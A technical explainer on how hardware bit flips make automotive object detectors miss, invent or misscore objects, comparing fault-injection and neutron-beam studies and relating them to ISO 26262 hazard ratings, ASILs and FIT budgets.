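N is the number of images processed. FP and FN are the counts of false and missed objects in an image without the fault, and FP′ and FN′ are the same counts with the fault. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. If 30 of 1,000 images gain or lose an object and another 5 produce invalid numbers, IVMOD_SDC is 3% and IVMOD_DUE is 0.5%.

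Bit flips in intermediate values silently corrupted the output for 0.4 to 1.8% of images, depending on the detector and dataset. Bit flips in weights did so for 1.5 to 4.2%, roughly twice as many. Invalid numbers appeared in about 0.9% of the runs with faults in YOLOv3's intermediate values and were very rare otherwise.

Almost all the damage from weight faults came from flips in the top exponent bit, which a random flip has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting. For intermediate values, flips in the three highest exponent bits produced most of the false detections. Flips in lower exponent bits sometimes made objects disappear but rarely created false ones.

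When a flip did corrupt an image, the corruption was often thorough. The table gives averages over the silently corrupted images. The scores are averages over all the objects the detector reported, first without the fault and then with it.

| Detector and dataset | Location of the flip | False objects added | Correct detections lost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | intermediate value | 333 | 42% | 0.52 → 0.99 |
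| YOLOv3, COCO | weight | 198 | 23% | 0.53 → 1.00 |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | intermediate value | 36 | 41% | 0.51 → 0.99 |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | weight | 59 | 22% | 0.52 → 1.00 |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | intermediate value | 174 | 47% | 0.65 → 0.99 |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | weight | 145 | 21% | 0.65 → 1.00 |
| RetinaNet, COCO | intermediate value | 33 | 16% | 0.11 → 0.79 |
| RetinaNet, COCO | weight | 7 | 4% | 0.11 → 0.62 |
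| Faster R-CNN, COCO | intermediate value | 0 | 25% | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | weight | 0 | 10% | 0.73 → 0.72 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | intermediate value | 0 | 33% | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | weight | 0 | 30% | 0.88 → 0.89 |

Hardware faults make YOLOv3 report false objects with near-certain scores and also miss real ones. The false detections may cause some of the misses through non-maximum suppression. Faster R-CNN adds almost no false objects but still loses a tenth to a third of its correct detections, and its scores don't reveal the problem. A monitor that flags unusually high confidence might therefore catch many faults in YOLOv3 but very few in Faster R-CNN.

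The averages do not show how losses are spread across images. A loss of 42% could mean that each corrupted image loses about two fifths of its objects, or that some images lose all of their objects and the others lose none. In the worst cases, flips in particular exponent bits removed about 90% of correct detections on average.

More ghosts also do not necessarily block more of the road. In YOLOv3, flips in intermediate values added 333 ghosts on COCO and 36 on KITTI, but the ghosts covered 37% of the image on COCO and 63% on KITTI. The average box grew from 2,300 to 34,500 pixels on KITTI but shrank from 11,200 to 4,300 on COCO, partly because some of the faulty boxes had no width or height. A planner would therefore have more trouble finding free space with the KITTI ghosts.

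### Why average precision misleads

Researchers usually measure a detector's accuracy by average precision (AP). To compute it for one class, they pool the predicted boxes from all images and rank them by confidence. At each rank, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and the overall score is the average AP across classes. AP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU with the real object is at least 0.5.

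A detector that finds the single car in each of ten images, with scores between 0.70 and 0.95, has an AP of 100%. If faults add ten false objects to every image, each with a score of 0.55, AP stays at 100% because all 100 false objects rank below the cars. If a fault instead adds ten false objects with a score of 1.00 to only one image, they take the first ten ranks, and precision is only 10/20 at the last car. AP falls to 50%, because the usual method assigns each recall level the highest precision found at that level or a higher one. The share of corrupted images is 100% in the first case and 10% in the second.

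Qutub and colleagues saw the second effect in YOLOv3. With one weight fault per image, its AP50 on KITTI fell from 89.4% to 34.4%, although only about 3.2% of the images had a corrupted output. If each of those roughly 32 images had 59 ghosts, they would contain about 1,900 in total, nearly all at the top of the ranking. AP falls most for rare classes, since a few ghosts can outnumber their real objects, and every class counts equally in the overall AP.

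Faults changed Faster R-CNN's AP50 by at most 0.8%. They silently corrupted 0.4 to 0.7% of images when they hit intermediate values and 1.5 to 1.8% when they hit weights. A small change in AP is expected when so few images are affected, but AP is misleading for comparing detectors. YOLOv3's AP falls sharply while Faster R-CNN's barely changes, even though their shares of corrupted images differ far less.

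IVMOD has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out how badly each image is corrupted.

### Ghosts that persist from frame to frame

A tracker can ignore a nonexistent object detected in only one frame, but a permanent fault acts on every frame. Qutub and colleagues tested permanent faults in YOLOv3 on a Lyft video of 126 frames, about four seconds long. In each run, they held a single exponent bit at 1 for the whole video. They tested 1,000 faults in weights and 1,000 in intermediate values, then scaled the resulting rates down to estimate the effect of random faults across all 32 bits.

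To decide whether an error persisted, they marked the pixels that false boxes covered and followed them with a simple tracker. A false detection counted as persistent at a given spot if it appeared there, or within 50 pixels, in at least 10 of the last 15 frames. At this video's frame rate, 15 frames last half a second, which they took as the critical time for reacting to a false target.

Faults in weights produced a persistent ghost 3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for faults in intermediate values. For ghosts that covered more than 15% of the image, the rates were 2.9% and 0.9%, so nearly all persistent ghosts from weight faults were large. When the top exponent bit of a weight was stuck at 1, a persistent ghost appeared 96% of the time, and these ghosts covered more than 81% of the image on average. That bit is one of 32, and 96% of 1/32 is 3%, so it accounts for practically all the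 persistent ghosts from weight faults.

Persistent misses were much less likely but could be severe. In one example, a fault hid about 62% of the area that detected objects should have occupied, and about 96% at its worst. The detector's own mistakes accounted for less than 1%.

These results also apply to transient flips in stored weights, which last until the software reloads the weights. Qutub and colleagues removed their transient faults after one image, so the stuck-bit experiment better represents a faulty weight that stays in memory during a drive. That experiment covers only one detector and one short video, though, and a longer drive would give a faulty weight more chances to cause different errors.

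### Tolerable and critical errors

Other researchers grade errors by how much they matter for driving. In *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor to evaluate object detection reliability in GPUs*, Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech (2018) computed precision and recall for each faulty output, using the fault-free boxes as the reference. An error has no impact if both stay at 100%, a minor impact if recall is 100% and precision is between 90% and 100%, and a major impact if recall falls below 100% or precision falls below 90%. The rule is stricter about misses because a false pedestrian usually causes an unnecessary stop, while a missed one can lead to a death. It suits crowded scenes better than scenes with few objects. With a car and a pedestrian in view, one false detection lowers precision to 2/3, which counts as a major impact. A single false detection can be minor only if the detector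 also reports at least nine real objects.

In one experiment, researchers injected faults into an early version of YOLO running on a GPU from 2012. About 74% of the faults in registers crashed the program, often because the register held a memory address. Faults in instruction results crashed it 12% of the time but were more likely to corrupt the output silently.

Later work by the same group uses only two grades. A silent corruption is tolerable if it changes the network's output but not the detections, and critical if it changes what the network detects. A change in confidence is therefore tolerable if the network still detects the same objects. Rech gives the examples of a detected object shifting by a few millimetres, which is tolerable, and a non-existent elephant appearing in front of the vehicle, which is critical.

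Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran detectors on GPUs in neutron beams in Britain and the United States to measure both grades under realistic conditions. The beams delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with about 13 per square centimetre per hour at sea level. Even so, the GPUs made less than one error per 1,000 runs, so two particles rarely corrupted the same run. The team tested an older GPU with and without error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits in the chip's memories. They tested a newer GPU only with ECC, because its main memory was too close to the processor to keep out of the beam.

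| Detector | GPU | Critical share without ECC | Critical share with ECC |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | Tesla K40 | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | Tesla K40 | 5% | 25% |
| YOLOv3, float16 | Tesla V100 | not tested | 21% |
| YOLOv3, float32 | Tesla V100 | not tested | 27% |

With ECC, critical errors make up a larger share of the remaining silent errors, even though there are fewer of them. ECC removes many single flips in memory, most of which the network would have tolerated anyway. It does not protect the arithmetic units or the scheduler, whose faults corrupt many values at once. Rech puts the reduction in silent errors at about tenfold. At that rate, for every 100 silent errors of YOLOv1 without ECC, 8 of them critical, there would be 10 with ECC, 6 of them critical, so ECC would remove nearly all the tolerable errors but only a quarter of the critical ones.

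The beam paper gives a different figure in one place, a fall of only 21% in YOLOv1's silent errors. That would leave 79 errors for every 100 without ECC, 48 of them critical, so ECC would have made critical errors six times as common. Rech's figure is much more consistent with the paper's conclusion that ECC barely reduces critical errors.

Comparing detectors by the share of their silent errors that are critical can also be misleading. Faster R-CNN has a lower share than YOLOv1, but its complex structure gave it more than ten times as many silent errors. With ECC on, the shares were 25% and 61%, so Faster R-CNN produced at least four times as many critical errors in the same beam.

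Crashes and hangs were more frequent than silent errors in every configuration. ECC raised the rate of crashes and hangs by up to 30%, because it stops the program when it finds two flipped bits that it cannot repair. Rech also reports more crashes and hangs than silent errors for two other GPUs, the Tegra X1 and the Titan X.

The team also injected faults into YOLOv3 in software to find out what kind of error causes critical failures. When they replaced one result with a random value, 26.9% of the errors were critical in float16 and 39.0% in float32. When they did so in 32 parallel threads, the shares rose to 45.7% and 50.1%. To keep the experiment manageable, they used only video frames that had already produced critical errors in the beam, so other frames might give lower figures.

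### Detectors on automotive GPUs

*Resiliency of automotive object detection networks on GPU architectures* (Lotfi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2019) examined both transient and permanent faults. According to Qutub and colleagues, its experiments included neutron beams and faults in the input image, but most of the images contained only one object, and there were no continuous videos. Single-object images can reveal a missed object or a detection of something that isn't there, but not a fault that makes the detector miss one pedestrian in a crowd while still detecting the others.

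Co-author Saxena (2021) later presented slides with results for object detection networks. Permanent faults in the input images corrupted the output in less than 1.8% of cases, while more than 60% of permanent faults in the weights had some effect. With the chip's protections switched on, transient faults caused no silent corruption. ECC and parity checks missed some permanent faults, so Saxena recommends testing the chip when the car starts and stops, and at intervals during the drive.

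The absence of silent corruption seems to conflict with the neutron-beam tests, in which critical errors occurred despite ECC. This may be partly because the beam tests used data-centre GPUs whose ECC covers only the memories, while "chip-level protections" can include checks on other circuits. An experiment can also miss rare failures if it tests too few faults. For example, zero failures in 3,000 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.1%.

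Saxena also gives rough fault rates for an unprotected chip, in failures in time (FIT), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. The rate is tens of thousands of FIT for transient faults and hundreds for permanent ones. Permanent faults could still corrupt detections about as often as transient faults if each one were much more likely to do so. For example, if 1% of transient faults at 20,000 FIT and 60% of permanent faults at 300 FIT corrupted detections, the resulting rates would be 200 and 180 FIT.

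### Transformers and newer YOLO versions

The results above are partly outdated, since YOLOv3 dates from 2018 and YOLOv1 is older. Many newer detectors are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from distant parts of the image. An error in an attention layer can therefore spread across the whole image at once, while a convolutional layer passes it only to nearby positions.

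In *Global Clipper*, Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) injected bit flips into two transformer detectors, DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR, and two convolutional ones, YOLOv3 and SSD. They ran about 3.3 million inferences on COCO, KITTI and the driving dataset BDD100K. One flipped bit in an attention layer of DINO-DETR was enough to fill an image with detections of objects that weren't there. Overall, though, the attention layers produced fewer faulty detections than the convolutional layers of YOLOv3 and SSD, with either one or ten flipped bits.

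The evidence is narrower than the team's conclusion that transformers are inherently more resilient. The experiments compared attention layers with convolutional layers, but DINO-DETR also contains a large convolutional network that processes the image first. A fault there could do the same kind of damage as in YOLOv3.

Without a safeguard, up to about 6% of the transformers' inferences were faulty. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.4 to 4.2% found in the 2022 experiments, because it covers only flips in the sign bit and the eight exponent bits, and it includes invalid numbers. If flips in the other 23 bits have no effect, 6% of flips in nine bits corresponds to 1.7% of flips in all 32, which is within the earlier range. Weight faults lowered DINO-DETR's AP50 on KITTI from 86.9% to 81.6%, a far smaller drop than YOLOv3's, although AP exaggerates such differences.

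For recent YOLO versions, much of the evidence comes from space research. In *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal*, Brown (2026) trained YOLO models to find aeroplanes in satellite images and ran them on a chip with configurable circuits. The faults were bit flips in the memory that defines those circuits, so a single flip could change the processor's wiring instead of a number. Up to 9% of the faults caused a hang or silent corruption, depending on model size and processor configuration. In a separate design that did not use AMD's ready-made processor, 2.55% of faults had an effect.

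In *Proton single-event effects tolerance testing of a vision processing unit*, a small version of YOLOv7 ran on a low-power vision chip in a proton beam. Post-processing filtered out many of the false predictions that the protons caused, so a test that skips this step will overcount false detections.

The term "fault injection" sometimes means giving a detector degraded images rather than causing hardware faults. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) tests YOLOv10, YOLO11 and a 2026 version of YOLO on blurred, dark or rainy camera images produced by an image generator. The chip computes correctly throughout, so the results don't show how bit flips affect detection.

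### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The table sets the main figures side by side.

| Source | Detector | Fault | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qutub and colleagues | YOLOv3, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN | one flip in an intermediate value | number of false or missed objects changes | 0.4–1.8% of images |
| Qutub and colleagues | same | one flip in a weight | same | 1.5–4.2% of images |
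| Qutub and colleagues | YOLOv3 | weight bit stuck at 1 | persistent ghost in a video | 3% of faults |
| Syed and colleagues | DINO-DETR, Lite-DETR | one flip in the top nine bits | changed objects or invalid numbers | up to about 6% of inferences |
| Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues | YOLOv3 | mixture of single and multiple errors | any silent corruption | 25.7% (float32), 27.6% (float16) of faults |
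| Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues | YOLOv3 with ECC | neutrons | changed detections | 27% (float32), 21% (float16) of silent errors |
| Saxena | automotive detectors | permanent fault in a weight | any effect on the output | over 60% of faults |
| Brown | YOLO on a configurable chip | flip in configuration memory | hang or silent corruption | up to 9% of faults |

Averaging these percentages would be meaningless because they have different denominators. The beam figures of 21% and 27% are shares of the errors that reached the output. The others are shares of injected faults or of images processed with a fault.

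The choice of fault can change the rate of corrupted outputs about ninefold for the same network. In float32, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that 2.9% of single bit flips corrupted YOLOv3's output, compared with 25.7% of the faults in their mixture. The effect of number format also depended on the fault, as switching from float32 to float16 more than tripled the rate for single bit flips but barely changed it for the mixture.

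Thresholds can differ even within one study. Qutub and colleagues took each detector's settings from its original publication. RetinaNet's average fault-free score was 0.11, so it must have reported many objects that a threshold of 0.50 would have discarded. With so many low-scoring detections, a small error has more chances to change the count. Results also vary between images, as Ruospo and colleagues found with only seven.

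The results agree reasonably well where conditions are similar. For single bit flips in float32, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that 2.9% corrupted YOLOv3's output in any way, and Qutub and colleagues found that at most 1.8% of flips in intermediate values changed the number of false or missed objects. The second figure should be lower because it leaves out small changes. The finding that weight faults do about twice as much harm as faults in intermediate values is more trustworthy than either rate alone, because it comes from a comparison within a single experiment rather than between experiments.

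How often a vehicle will fail also depends on how often faults occur, which these percentages don't measure. *Assessment of radiation induced soft error* (2024) gives an absolute failure rate for a detector on unmanned boats. Neutron tests produced 77 failures from silent corruption, including missed and false objects. The more resilient of two software versions had a rate of 34.3 FIT at sea level, or one failure in about 29 million hours, so a fleet of a million such boats running at once would have one about every 29 hours. At Lake Titicaca, high in the Andes, the rate was 308.6 FIT, nine times as high, because the thinner air stops fewer neutrons.

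A common test would make such figures easier to compare. NASA (2024) ran YOLOv5 on an accelerator chip in a proton beam, partly to start developing a baseline method for testing such chips. For cars, a useful baseline would also have to specify the images, the confidence threshold and the definition of a failure.

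## What the failure classes mean for safety requirements

Fault-injection experiments measure how often a hardware fault corrupts a detector's output. Carmakers also have to decide how often they can accept such corruption, which depends on what the vehicle does with the corrupted output. Under ISO 26262, they start from the harm a malfunction could cause on the road and work back to the requirements for the chip.

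### From a hazard to a technical requirement

Engineers begin with hazards, which are dangerous ways the vehicle could behave when its electronics malfunction. Failing to brake for a person in the car's path is a hazard. Losing a box from a list of detections is not, because a missing box hurts nobody unless the car acts on it. The engineers combine each hazard with the situations in which it could occur and rate every combination on three scales, described by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*:

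- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive).
- Exposure, the probability of being in the situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The ratings determine the ASIL, the grade that sets how strict the safety requirements are. The standard uses a table for this, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer as long as none is zero. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals are rated QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality control is enough. Abbaspour and colleagues give unintended airbag deployment as an example of ASIL D, some kinds of unintended braking as C, camera failures as B and the loss of both rear lights as A.

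Each hazard with an ASIL needs a safety goal, such as "the vehicle shall not hit a pedestrian because its driving system failed to respond". A goal that covers several situations takes the highest ASIL among them. Engineers then break the goal down into functional requirements, which describe what the vehicle must do, and technical requirements, which assign the work to particular parts and set limits on it. The detector's requirements are technical requirements and inherit the goal's ASIL.

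Engineers can split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. For example, an ASIL D requirement may become two ASIL B requirements, one for the camera system and one for the radar. Each part can then follow a less strict development process, but the numerical hardware targets still apply to the whole safety goal.

### Targets for random hardware faults

ISO 26262 sets three numerical targets for random hardware faults:

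| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of hardware failures that violate the safety goal | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |

The values for ASIL B are recommendations, and ASIL A has none. At 10 FIT, or 10 failures per billion hours of operation, a million cars that each drive for an hour a day would have one failure about every 100 days.

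The single-point fault metric measures how much of the hardware's total fault rate the design keeps from violating the safety goal directly:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of faults that can violate the goal on their own) / (total fault rate)

The numerator includes faults in parts without a safeguard and faults that a safeguard fails to catch. Designers can therefore improve a chip's score either by adding fault detection or by building the chip so that most faults do no harm.

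The latent fault metric covers faults that have no effect at first and stay hidden. For instance, an error-correcting circuit may break without affecting the detector until a particle flips a bit that the circuit should have repaired. The metric is the share of the remaining fault rate that does not come from such hidden faults.

A safeguard must also detect the fault and bring the vehicle to a safe state, such as a lower speed or a stop at the roadside, within the fault-tolerant time interval. This interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safeguard responds. A detector crash does not necessarily violate the safety goal if the vehicle reaches a safe state in time. Reaching a safe state is harder for a driverless car than for a car with a driver, because its perception system still has to work while it pulls over.

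### Broken hardware and weak performance

A detector can miss a pedestrian because a bit flipped in one of its weights, or because the pedestrian is wearing dark clothes at night. The planner receives the same list of detections either way, but different standards cover the two causes. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, including random hardware faults and design errors such as software bugs. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers systems that work as designed but do not perform well enough, as well as foreseeable misuse.

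Hardware faults and performance limits also require different evidence. For a hardware fault, engineers estimate how often it occurs and what share of cases the safeguards catch. For a performance limit, they look for the conditions that trigger it, test the vehicle in them and compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion, for example that the automated function be no more dangerous than a competent human driver.

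Abbaspour and colleagues describe a hazard that the two standards treat differently. A car's system misidentifies an ordinary road beside a motorway as the motorway itself and offers automated steering. They rate severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2, a total of 6, so the hazard gets no ASIL under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because severity and controllability are both above zero.

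Many parts that run perception networks in driver-supervised cars, including AI accelerators, are rated QM, a level for which ISO 26262 sets no FIT target. The same chip could need much stronger protection in a driverless car, where nobody is ready to take over.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements both standards for systems that contain AI. It describes a safety lifecycle that covers requirements for the AI system, its training data, testing and monitoring on the road. Developers must link each safety requirement to requirements for the data. For example, if the detector must find children as reliably as adults, the data must include enough images of children. Developers must also reapprove a modified AI system before it returns to service. ISO/PAS 8800 does not replace ISO 26262, which still provides the FIT targets.

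The networks' own errors are far more frequent than the hardware failures that safety standards allow. In an example AI safety requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues, a module that checks whether the car is on a permitted road may make one false classification every ten hours. That is 100 million per billion hours, while the ASIL D limit for hardware failures is 10 per billion hours (10 FIT). The figures are not directly comparable, because a false classification rarely violates a safety goal, but the gap raises the question of why rare hardware faults matter.

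These failure classes matter for safety requirements because they can invalidate engineers' reasons for accepting the network's ordinary errors. A fault-free detector that misses a distant pedestrian will usually detect the same person as the car gets closer. A stuck bit in a weight can make the detector miss a nearby pedestrian for many frames, or report many nonexistent objects on the road with confidence scores close to 1.

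### The same failure at different ASILs

An ASIL applies to what the vehicle does in a particular situation, so none of the three failure classes has one of its own. The ratings below are illustrative, and a safety team would have to justify each one.

| Detector failure | Situation and effect | Ratings | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | driverless car does not brake for a pedestrian in a city street | S3, E4, C3 | D |
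| No prediction | same street, with an attentive driver who can brake | S3, E4, C2 | C |
| No prediction | driverless car touches a pedestrian in a car park at walking pace | S1, E3, C3 | A |
| Wrong detection | ghost causes hard braking on a busy motorway | S3, E4, C2 | C |
| Wrong detection | ghost causes braking in slow city traffic | S1, E4, C1 | QM |
| Incorrect confidence | track of a pedestrian starts two seconds late, and a driverless car brakes too late | S3, E4, C3 | D |
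| Incorrect confidence | track starts one frame late, with no effect on braking | no hazard | none |

Lower confidence can lead to an ASIL D hazard even when the detector still reports the pedestrian. Missing a pedestrian who is walking away on the far pavement may lead to no hazard. If the vehicle brakes for a ghost object, controllability depends mainly on whether the drivers behind can stop in time.

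Wrong detections can also contribute to different hazards. A ghost object may make the car brake without cause, while a misplaced bounding box may make it steer towards a real pedestrian. Engineers therefore have to trace each kind of wrong detection to a vehicle action before they can rate the hazard.

### Limits on size, duration and distance

A usable safety requirement has to state which pedestrians the detector must detect and how long the car can operate safely without detecting them. "The detector shall not miss pedestrians" is not a testable requirement, because every detector misses some.

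A car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and braking at 7 m/s² needs 13.9² / (2 × 7) = 13.8 metres to stop. If the software and brakes take another half second to respond, the car travels 7 metres further, so it needs about 21 metres in total. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the detector has 9 metres, or roughly 0.67 seconds, to detect them before it is too late to stop. At 70 km/h the car would need about 37 metres, so braking alone could not prevent the collision even with a perfect detector.

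With 40 frames per second, 0.67 seconds is about 26 frames. Engineers would set a lower limit to leave time for safeguards and for wet roads. The requirements for the three examples could then read as follows, with all limits chosen for illustration:

- At speeds up to 50 km/h, a hardware fault shall not make the detector miss a person at least 1 metre tall, in the car's path and at most 30 metres ahead, in more than 12 of any 20 consecutive frames.
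- A hardware fault shall not make the detector report a non-existent object at least 0.5 metres wide, in the car's path and at most 60 metres ahead, in more than 4 of any 20 consecutive frames.
- A hardware fault shall not lower the confidence in a person at least 1 metre tall and at most 40 metres ahead so that the tracker starts the person's track more than 4 frames late.

All three use the fault-free run as the reference. The first two use a window of 20 frames because, under a limit of 12 consecutive missed frames, the detector could miss a pedestrian for 12 frames, detect them for one, and miss them for another 12 without exceeding the limit.

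The ghost limit is stricter because a car may start braking as soon as it accepts the object. Braking at 6 m/s² for a tenth of a second slows the car by about 2 km/h, which following drivers can handle, but a full second of braking would slow it by 22 km/h.

The confidence requirement sets no limit on the score itself, because a drop delays the track only if the score falls below the tracker's threshold. A delay of 4 frames lasts a tenth of a second, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

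Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of a requirement that uses confidence differently. The module that checks whether the car is on a permitted road must compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, which alerts the driver and slows the car. A hardware fault that holds the score at 0.95 would prevent this request, so a vehicle that relies on such a rule also needs a requirement against falsely high scores.

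### A failure budget

A budget shows whether the requirements fit within the FIT target. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the hardware that runs the detector has a raw fault rate of 500 FIT, 2% of the faults make the detector miss an object, and the safeguards fail to detect 10% of those:

500 FIT × 2% × 10% = 1 FIT

Not every missed object violates the safety goal, so the table also shows the share of undetected failures that violate the corresponding requirement, for instance by lasting too long. These figures are also invented.

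| Class | Faults that cause it | Undetected | Undetected failures | Break the requirement | Counted against the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 2% | 10% | 1 FIT | 20% | 0.2 FIT |
| Wrong detection (ghost) | 3% | 10% | 1.5 FIT | 10% | 0.15 FIT |
| Incorrect confidence | 4% | 50% | 10 FIT | 1% | 0.1 FIT |

Incorrect confidence is the most frequent undetected failure in this example but contributes the least. Missed pedestrians and late tracks count against the same safety goal and total 0.3 FIT. Ghost detections count against a separate goal, that the car must not brake hard without cause. The FIT target for each goal covers the whole system, including sensors, power supply and brakes, so the detector's hardware can use only part of it.

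In this budget, the single-point fault metric also depends heavily on evidence that most faults are harmless. If only 1 of the 500 FIT can violate the goal, the metric is 1 − 1/500 = 99.8%, enough for ASIL D. If the engineers cannot prove that the other faults are harmless, they have to treat all 500 FIT as dangerous. The safeguards then miss 50 FIT, so the metric is 90%, just enough for ASIL B.

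Multiplying the percentages is valid only if the 10% applies to the harmful faults. A safeguard may catch 90% of all faults but far fewer of the harmful ones. In the neutron-beam tests of YOLOv1, for example, error-correcting memory probably removed only a quarter of the silent errors that changed the detections. If 75% of the harmful faults went undetected, the same calculation would give 500 × 2% × 75% = 7.5 FIT.

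The raw fault rate matters just as much. If it were 20,000 FIT, which is in line with Saxena's rough figure for transient faults in an unprotected chip, the original percentages would give 40 FIT. That is four times the ASIL D limit for the whole system.

### FIdelity and the 9.5 FIT result

*FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) calculates such a rate for NVDLA, a public Nvidia accelerator design. It covers transient faults in flip-flops, the small storage elements inside the chip's logic. For each type of flip-flop, the study used the design to work out which output values a flipped bit could corrupt, then corrupted those values in software. About 38% of the flip-flops hold a result or partial sum, where a flip corrupts one output value. Another 38% hold an input or weight on its way to the multipliers, where a flip can corrupt up to 16. About 11% control a whole layer's computation,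 where a flip can corrupt nearly all of the layer's output values.

To check the method, the team simulated 60,000 faults in the circuit design. In all 8,262 cases where a fault in a data-carrying flip-flop corrupted a layer's output, the software model produced exactly the same wrong values. Flipping single bits in software without this analysis underestimated the failure rate by a factor of up to 25.

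In their main study, He and colleagues ran 46 million fault injections in five networks, one of them a YOLO detector. They multiplied the raw fault rate by the share of faults that led to a failure and got 9.5 FIT for YOLO. To set an allowance, they applied the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT to the whole chipset of a self-driving car. NVDLA's flip-flops take up about 2% of the area, so they were given 2% of the limit, which came to less than 0.2 FIT. The unprotected design's failure rate was almost 50 times its allowance.

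This is strong evidence that networks need protection despite their natural tolerance of errors. However, the 9.5 FIT depends on how He and colleagues define a failure. They count a run as failed if its precision score differs by more than 10% from that of the fault-free run, or if the system shows an anomaly such as a time-out. The figure therefore combines ghosts, misplaced boxes and time-outs, although a vehicle can respond to a time-out much more easily than to a ghost.

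The count may leave out some dangerous failures. He and colleagues do not explain how they calculate precision. If it is the share of reported boxes that are correct, a fault that removes the box around one of several correctly detected pedestrians leaves precision at 100%. A fault that delays tracking by lowering a detection's confidence would also go uncounted.

Other choices raise the figure. The model counts every fault in an active flip-flop that controls a whole layer as a failure, although about 9.5% of these faults were harmless in the circuit simulations. These flip-flops contribute the largest share of the total. Most of their faults would be silent, since only 72 of the roughly 1,600 that disturbed a layer in the circuit simulations ended in a time-out. For three image classifiers, the rate stayed above 0.2 FIT even when the team assumed perfect protection for these flip-flops.

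The comparison with ASIL D is also stricter than the standard. The 10 FIT limit applies to violations of a safety goal, whereas He and colleagues count corrupted outputs. A transient fault in a flip-flop typically spoils one frame, which the three example requirements would tolerate. Bringing 9.5 FIT down to 0.2 would require about 98% of the failures to be harmless to the vehicle or caught by a safeguard. That is plausible for errors that last a single frame, but the carmaker has to prove it. Dividing the limit by chip area is also a convention that a designer could change.

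### Lane keeping with a faulty network

Driving simulations can show how many corrupted outputs lead to danger. Hegde and colleagues tested this for lane keeping with a two-step method called TIARA. They used nine scenarios: a straight road, a bend and a road with another vehicle changing lanes, each in daylight, at night and in rain. They first flipped the most significant bit of each of the 7.94 million weights in YOLOP, one at a time, and used three still images per scenario to measure how far the estimated lane centre moved. They then took the 1,000 worst faults for each scenario and let the faulty network steer a simulated car for 23 seconds.

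Even among these worst-ranked faults, very few made the car leave its lane. Hegde and colleagues report 2 such events in daylight, 3 at night and 9 in rain, and conclude that the steering controller masked 99.1 to 99.8% of the faults. These percentages match 2 and 9 events in 1,000 runs. But each condition had 3,000 runs across three roads, so if the counts cover all three roads, 0.07 to 0.3% of the faults forced the car out of its lane.

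Large steering errors were much more common than lane departures. In the night runs with the other vehicle, 70% of the faults pushed the steering angle beyond 1.5 times its fault-free value. In one run, a fault raised the peak steering angle to 45 times the normal value, but the controller corrected most of the effect on the car's path.

An experimenter can use the ranking from still images to discard faults that are unlikely to matter, but not to predict which of the remaining ones will cause an accident. Hegde and colleagues compared 200 high-ranked faults, 200 low-ranked faults and 200 that had not changed the lane estimate. The low-ranked faults affected the car no more than those that had left the estimate unchanged. A small test with ten faults on a real embedded computer produced the same two lane departures as the simulation.

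There are two reasons not to apply the low failure rate to object detection. The car drove at only 12 km/h in the main test, and Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds. They also don't say which bit they mean by "most significant". Taken literally, it is the sign bit of a floating-point number, where a fault does far less damage than in the top exponent bit.

A fault can be harmless for steering but dangerous for a pedestrian. No fault in layers 15 to 33 of YOLOP changed the lane estimate, partly because some of those layers mainly detect objects and find free road. A lane controller can also correct its course in the next frame, but a planner cannot brake for a pedestrian the detector has missed.

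### Perception errors at a junction

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) tested errors that resemble the three failure classes more closely. A simulated driverless car had to cross a one-way street between five cars that had right of way and reached 54 km/h. The team changed the information sent to the car's controller, without simulating a faulty chip. They ran the scene 8,695 times without added errors and 9,661 times with them.

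The table compares the odds of a collision with those in the runs without added errors, which were about 1 in 100.

| Added error | Odds of a collision |
|---|---|
| Missed car | 5.2 times |
| Everything in part of the view hidden | 4.9 times |
| Non-existent car | 2.2 times |
| All information late | 1.8 times |

Missed objects were thus more dangerous than ghosts in this scene. However, the comparison understates the danger of ghosts. When a ghost makes a car brake hard on a motorway, the main danger is a rear-end collision, which the simulation could not produce because no car was following.

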